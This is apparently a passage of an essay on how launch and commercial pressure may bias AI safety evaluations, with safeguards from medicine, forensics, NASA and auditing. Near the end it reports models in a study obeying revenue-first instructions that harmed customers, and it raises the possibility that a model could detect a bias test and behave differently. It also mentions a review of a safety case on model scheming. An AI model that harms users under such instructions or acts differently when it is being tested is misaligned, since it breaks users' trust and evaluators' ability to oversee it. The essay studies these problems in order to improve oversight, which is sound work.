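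In late November, Axios reported on safety worries inside OpenAI and Anthropic, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the report, many employees doubted that the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Some also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

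That fear is a prediction, and the published summaries don't connect it to a decision anyone had seen executives make. The disagreement doesn't show bias either, since colleagues may have started with different beliefs about how hard such models are to control.

The companies' replies were more specific. Anthropic said it might hold back a release even at a commercial cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security (Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*). An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Inc. Russia notes that OpenAI had already described pauses in training and the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra on 18 November. These examples show that both companies sometimes accept delay, but the companies chose which examples to give.

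### Who speaks and who stays quiet

People who speak publicly aren't a random sample of staff. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and 100 of them think launches are compromising safety. If one in ten of those 100 speaks publicly, and one in 300 of the other 900 does, the public will hear from ten critics and three defenders. Critics would then make up more than three-quarters of the people speaking, though they are only a tenth of the staff.

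The opposite can happen if critics are afraid. From at least 2019 until 2024, OpenAI made departing staff sign a promise never to criticise it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. In 2024, current and former staff publicly complained about such agreements and said the company was putting profits and growth first. The newsletter Platformer asked what they were still leaving out (*What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*).

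More recently, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three say they acted within the company's norms at the time, and that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in defending themselves, but they also write that before the dismissals they could raise concerns and disagree openly. This is useful evidence in OpenAI's favour, because they had little reason to flatter the company.

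Some commenters on Robinson's essay said that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how many shares they own. This would help, though perhaps not in the way they expected. Criticism is more credible from someone who still owns shares, because she loses money if people believe her, than from someone who has sold her shares and can speak without that loss.

People who leave may also see the company differently from those who stay. Robinson thought he should have stayed to push for change but found this nearly impossible at OpenAI's pace, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Others may have stayed because they thought they could still influence decisions, or because they saw nothing wrong.

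At least some staff who stay at AI companies share the worries of those who leave. After the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives, one of his former colleagues wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying" (The Irish Times). Named staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke publicly about the danger or called for a slowdown. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development. But someone who thinks the industry is moving too fast may still think their own team reads its test results fairly.

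Few insiders have publicly disputed that the work is hurried. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, came closest to defending the company. The Vanguard's *Balancing Act* reports that he said a significant number of staff worked on safety, on problems such as biological weapons and self-harm, and that OpenAI published too little of their work. But he also described building Codex, OpenAI's coding product, in a seven-week sprint. His account is better evidence that some people at OpenAI care about safety than that they are free of schedule pressure.

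### How close the testimony comes to a particular result

The table grades the main accounts by who made the claim and what the pressure is supposed to have affected.

| Account | Who makes the claim | What pressure reportedly affected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Anonymous staff, through reporters | Time for testing |
| o1, 2024 | Anonymous staff, through reporters | The decision to launch |
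| Outside testers, July 2026 | Named and anonymous testers, mostly first-hand | Time, cost and access |
| Emails to OpenAI executives | Anonymous staff, with messages that reporters saw | Monitoring during tests |
| David Robinson | Named, first-hand | The general level of care |
| Axios, November 2026 | Anonymous staff, through reporters | Executives' future decisions |

The evidence of schedule pressure at OpenAI is strong. People with different jobs and interests have described it for more than two years, and even a member of the preparedness team who defended the GPT-4o tests admitted that the launch had squeezed the time for them. The evidence about Anthropic is thinner and consists mostly of general remarks and fears, although the company said that staff had worked on the tests of Opus 4.6 under time pressure.

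None of these people describes an evaluator who judged a particular result harmless because a launch was close. Fortune's report on the dispute about o1 doesn't include the test results or explain how anyone interpreted them.

Their silence is only weak evidence that it never happened, because test results are confidential and former staff may face legal trouble if they reveal them. Suppose there is an even chance that such a case exists, and a one in five chance that we would have heard about it if it did. Hearing nothing would then lower the chance that it exists only slightly, from 50% to about 44%.

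An evaluator might also be unable to report her own bias, as Moore and colleagues' agents largely were. She could accurately describe the pressure, including the launch date and the executive who kept mentioning it, and still sincerely say that three captured accounts in ten runs were nothing to worry about.

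## Safeguards for the judgement and the evidence for them

Safeguards are more likely to work if they change what an evaluator knows, when she has to commit to a judgement, or who can overrule her, because she won't remove a bias she can't see by trying harder.

### Settling the rules before the score

The easiest safeguard is a page of rules that the team writes before it runs the test. In the invented network test, the evaluators chose their scoring rule after they knew the results. They could have written beforehand that a captured account counts as a success and that they would repeat any run in which the server crashed.

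Medicine provides some of the best evidence that such rules matter. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. After 2000, researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and only 2 of 25 trials reported a significant benefit on it. Ordinary heart care also improved over those years, which left less for new drugs to improve, so registration may not explain the whole fall. But about half of the later trials found a benefit on some other outcome, which the researchers could have presented as the main one if they hadn't already registered a different one.

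The page should also specify what happens when a result is unclear. Suppose a model with a true success rate of 50% is dangerous and one with a rate of 20% is harmless. If the warning line is one in three, a model needs 4 successes in 10 attempts to trigger a deeper study. The test would then miss 17% of the dangerous models and send 12% of the harmless ones to a study. A "cannot rule out" rule that also triggers a study at 3 successes would reduce misses to 5% but raise unnecessary studies to 32%. A company can judge this trade-off more easily in a quiet month than in the week before a launch, when everyone would know whose launch the study would delay.

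AI companies set only some of their decision rules before they see the results. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds in advance, but Anthropic surveyed its staff about Opus 4.6 without first saying how many worried answers would be too many. Rules also go out of date, as Anthropic's rule-out tests did, so a company needs a way to change them, and whoever changes a rule shouldn't already have the new model's score. Waivers need the same care, as the history of the space shuttle's O-rings shows.

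### Hiding the launch date from the judge

Once the results are in, a company can keep irrelevant facts from the person judging the results. In a 2006 study of forensic judgement, the psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues gave five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints and told them it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Each examiner was actually looking at a pair that he or she had declared a match in a real case years earlier. The examiners were supposed to ignore the story, but three now said the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and one still called them a match.

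That experiment was tiny, and its hint was unusually strong. In a second study, Dror and Greg Hampikian (2011) used a DNA mixture from a real rape case. The original analysts knew that another suspect had accused a certain man, and they concluded that his DNA could be in the mixture. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. Only one agreed with the original conclusion, 12 excluded the man, and four found the data inconclusive. The 17 worked in a different laboratory, which may account for some of the difference. They also disagreed with one another, so hiding the context didn't make the evidence clear.

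Dror and others recommend giving examiners information in stages. The examiner first records what the crime-scene evidence shows, then sees the suspect's sample and notes any change of mind. A similar procedure would suit the network test. A colleague could cut the end off each of the ten logs, so that the evaluator decides which runs were valid before she knows which succeeded. She would then find the two server crashes and the leaked password without knowing whether they raised or lowered the score.

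The launch date is harder to hide because in most companies everybody knows it. The colleague could mix in logs from older models without saying which are new, but adding two old sets for every new one would triple the evaluator's reading. Hiding too much also does harm, because the evaluator needs to know, for example, if earlier models often captured accounts through leaked passwords.

Anthropic told the staff in its Opus 4.6 survey what their answers would help to decide, although they could have answered questions about what the model can do without knowing this.

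### When it helps to answer to somebody

Companies often rely on accountability, the expectation that people will have to explain their judgements. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that it makes people more self-critical only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and how people reached their answer. If people know the audience's view, they tend to adopt it, and if they have already committed themselves, they tend to defend what they said.

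An internal safety committee may well be informed and legitimate. But the members of OpenAI's are company leaders, and a week before a launch an evaluator can probably guess what they hope to hear. Outside reviewers whose opinions the evaluator doesn't know would better meet Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Even then, more effort doesn't always improve judgement. In some experiments, people who expected to justify themselves gave more weight to irrelevant details.

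It matters a lot whether a company holds evaluators to account for outcomes or for method. Per thousand models, the judge in the earlier signal-detection example missed 17 dangers and raised 356 false alarms before she came under pressure, and missed 77 and raised 90 afterwards. If every false alarm comes to light but only 5% of missed dangers do, her visible mistakes fall from about 357 to 94. A manager who counts mistakes would congratulate her, although her errors now do more harm. A manager who read a sample of her reasoning might notice that she now demands more evidence before raising an alarm.

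### Speaking up and stopping work

An evaluator who thinks a committee is wrong needs another way to raise the concern. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* asks staff to speak up about anything that "feels off" and could create a serious safety risk. It treats AI safety concerns separately from misconduct, which is sensible because a colleague who interprets a borderline result too favourably hasn't broken a rule. In 2025, GPT-4o testers also used the word "off" when they spoke up about the model, and OpenAI launched it anyway. A route for concerns therefore achieves little unless someone is required to act on them.

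At OpenAI, the escalation route ends with the board's Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide safety and security matters. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained that condition when OpenAI restructured. It removes commercial pressure from the directors' legal duties in these decisions, but they can judge only the concerns that reach them. Before the Challenger launch, the engineers' objections never reached the officials who made the final decision. If NASA had required any written recommendation to delay to go straight to its most senior officials, following the rule would have taken one phone call.

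Legal protection may encourage people to use such routes. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, forbids AI developers to punish staff who work on catastrophic risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger, and requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. Three captured accounts in ten runs might not be specific or substantial enough to qualify. The evidence on whistleblowers comes mostly from fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can claim part of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Such rewards seem to encourage reporting, but a misjudged test result produces no recovered money to share. In most cases where the researchers could identify the employee, that person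 said they had lost their job, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed.

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the dismissals give other employees a reason to hesitate before mentioning a doubtful result to an outsider.

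Authority to stop work is the last resort, and it helps only if the person who has it already believes there is a danger. The Deepwater Horizon crew had the power to stop but thought the well had passed its test. OpenAI's newer rule of pausing by default after the most severe alerts is better in this respect because nobody has to be convinced first, but it leads to unnecessary pauses.

### Engineers outside the programme

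An organisation can also give the judgement to people who don't answer to the managers who want to launch. After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority to be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It was meant to stop managers from waiving rules for their own hardware, as they had with the O-rings.

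NASA created such an authority under its chief engineer, and in 2006 replaced it with a system run through its field centres. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some people in the office developing NASA's new Moon rocket and capsule held technical authority while also doing programme jobs that involved cost and schedule. It warned that this could impair these people's independence, and noted that the Columbia board had criticised a similar arrangement.

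NASA still had technical authorities when it flew Starliner, yet it accepted thruster problems that nobody had solved. We can't know how much worse its decisions would have been without them. But Starliner suggests a limit to this kind of independence. NASA as a whole wanted a second supplier, so even an engineer outside the programme worked for an organisation that wanted the launch. An AI evaluator with a separate boss and budget would have the same conflict if everyone in the company owned shares.

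### Outsiders with a desk at the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outside auditors check AI companies' safety claims using confidential information, including staff interviews and records of how the company makes safety decisions. It describes four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, and at the highest, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered. Nobody can yet do audits at the top two levels. The paper recommends the second level, which relies less on what a company says about itself, as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

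To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body to accredit auditors and remove bad ones. They are less definite about who should pay auditors, saying only that alternatives to payment by the audited company need urgent exploration. This may be the most important gap, since in Gujarat, assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and checking their accuracy together cut false reports by about 80%. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this sort of work and might gain from more of it.

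In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic's evaluators have started. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR staff had desks, company computers and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but can't veto what METR publishes, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's other staff, including those working with Anthropic on separate projects, can't see the team's work.

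Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic pays Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

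OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff were due to start in early December for six weeks. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests OpenAI refused, and the safety committee of OpenAI's board will get the full report.

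Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay of four months for a team of six. The team can talk freely only to staff OpenAI approved in advance, and according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. A remark such as "we were told to finish by Friday" would be very hard to establish independently.

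The table compares three of these arrangements with two from outside AI.

| Who checks | Who selects them | Who pays | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, from its own funds | Anthropic or METR |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic or Faculty |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which approves each person | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI or Transluce |
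| NASA's technical authority | NASA, outside the programme | NASA, outside the programme | NASA's leadership |
| Auditors in the Gujarat trial | A random draw | A central fund | The researchers and the regulator |

An outside assessor that takes no fee from a developer avoids one source of pressure but still depends on the developer for access. Transluce hopes to do a longer assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI will decide whether it happens. METR reports raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, which makes it less exposed to pressure than most assessors, but it still can't study an unreleased model without an invitation.

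METR's record at Anthropic is encouraging so far, because it has reported findings that a reviewer anxious to please the company would have had reasons to soften. METR reviewed Anthropic's survey before it had staff inside the company. It worked from a version of Anthropic's report that included five passages left out of the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). That was enough to find the mistake in the survey result. In November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and people who read it called for new regulation.

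Most of the new assessments, though, examine models rather than the people who judge them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* observes that none of the four assessments at OpenAI will check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Transluce's planned second assessment comes closest, since OpenAI intends to share information for it on how test results affect release decisions. If that goes ahead, outsiders could compare what evaluators found with what executives read.

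These arrangements are all voluntary, and laws could help. Illinois now has a law on AI audits, and California has a registry of AI auditors. A legal duty stops a company from refusing an audit, but making audits compulsory in Gujarat didn't make them honest. A registry can keep out unqualified auditors, and those on it risk removal if somebody checks their work. But if companies can choose any auditor on the list, a strict auditor can still lose business to a lenient one.

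Courts and prosecutors don't depend on a company's goodwill. California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general alleges is a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The case may take years, but it could force OpenAI to produce the kind of records that investigators obtained from Boeing.

### Disclosing a conflict can make advice worse

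A company that can't remove an evaluator's conflict of interest can at least disclose it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosure in its protocols, and Brundage and colleagues would make disclosure compulsory. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure on its own can backfire.

In one experiment, people guessed the value of a jar of coins that they saw briefly from a distance. Each had an adviser who had studied the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

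| Adviser's pay | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For an accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| For a high guess, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| For a high guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made people discount the advice by about $6 instead of $3, but the advisers had raised their advice by $4, so the guesses ended up further from those in the group with honest incentives. Advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or felt that people who had been warned could look after themselves.

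Advisers in the experiment could not avoid the conflict of interest. When Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept one, they declined more often if they would have to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore help most while a company is still choosing its evaluator. If a system card disclosed that the evaluators own shares, readers would know to be suspicious, but not how much to add to the 30%.

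### Arguing that a system is safe

OpenAI now requires safety cases, in which a company writes down why it thinks a model is safe enough. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, objected to this approach in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret what they find accordingly, so engineers should try to show that it is unsafe. For the invented model, that would mean starting with the three captured accounts and asking what it might do with a better scaffold. Leveson also found little evidence that safety cases work better than other methods, and the Nimrod safety case shows that they can be badly flawed.

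A test report can also be biased, and a written argument is at least easier to challenge. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case tried to do some of what Leveson wants. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, each of the six first read the case alone and listed concerns, so that they wouldn't influence each other. Two of them looked for reasons each step might fail, then criticised each other's lists. The team also wrote arguments for the opposite conclusion and developed the three most promising.

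They also noticed that DeepMind had not said what would make the case invalid. This matters because the case assumes the models lack some abilities that DeepMind is trying to give them. A safety case for the network test might include the condition that it lapses if any later model captures an account in more than a third of runs.

The review took each person about one day a week for three months, so it could hardly fit into the week before a launch. A company could ask two of its own staff to write the opposing argument in a few days, and pay them the same whichever side prevails. They would still work for the company, but finding danger would count as success in their assignment.

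### An AI model as judge

AI models already do much of the reading and scoring in safety tests, so it matters whether commercial pressure can affect them, even though they own no shares and have no careers. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *The Missing Red Line*, had eight models act as sales assistants in 32 invented situations, such as selling food supplements to a diabetic. The products that earned the company more could also do more harm. They wrote five versions of the instructions for each situation, from a neutral one to one that called revenue "the only metric" and told the model to leave out caveats that might put customers off.

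A judge model scored each conversation from 1, if the assistant protected the customer, to 10, if it complied fully with the harmful instructions. Petrova and Burden counted 7 or more as a catastrophic failure. Under the most extreme instructions, six of the eight models failed catastrophically in 17% to 41% of scenarios. Grok 4.1, which failed most often, told a user on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions. GPT-5.2 failed in 2% of scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. None of the models became significantly more careful when the possible harm was greater.

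Claude Opus 4.5 judged the responses, including its own. Human raters broadly agreed with its scores, and Petrova and Burden found almost no sign that it favoured itself. Pressure did not cause every failure. One model, given the neutral instructions, helped a 19-year-old deceive their parents about a trip to Syria.

This setting differs greatly from judging a model's test results. The assistants had an explicit order to put revenue first, which nobody is likely to write into a safety judge's instructions. The experiment shows that some models obey such orders, but not that a model would call three captured accounts harmless because it had read that the launch was on Friday.

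Pressure can more easily affect an automated judge through the people who run it, because they choose the model, write its instructions and decide when to run it again. Suppose a judge calls a borderline log dangerous half the time, and a team tries four wordings of the instructions. If the verdicts are independent, there is a 94% chance that the judge will clear the log under at least one wording, and the team can find reasons in good faith to prefer that wording. The team should therefore settle the wording before the test, as with any other scoring rule.

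AI judges also make mistakes unrelated to pressure. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They reported that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers" (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)). One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, added that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

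Automated judges have one advantage over people, which is that a company can easily test them for bias. It could show a judge 400 old logs twice, in separate sessions, adding a sentence in one session that says the launch is tomorrow. If the added sentence changed 30 verdicts from dangerous to harmless and only 10 the other way, the company would know that the launch date had made the judge more lenient. It can't do this with a person, who would remember the logs. A model might detect the test and behave differently, so the logs and the sentence would have to look like ordinary work.
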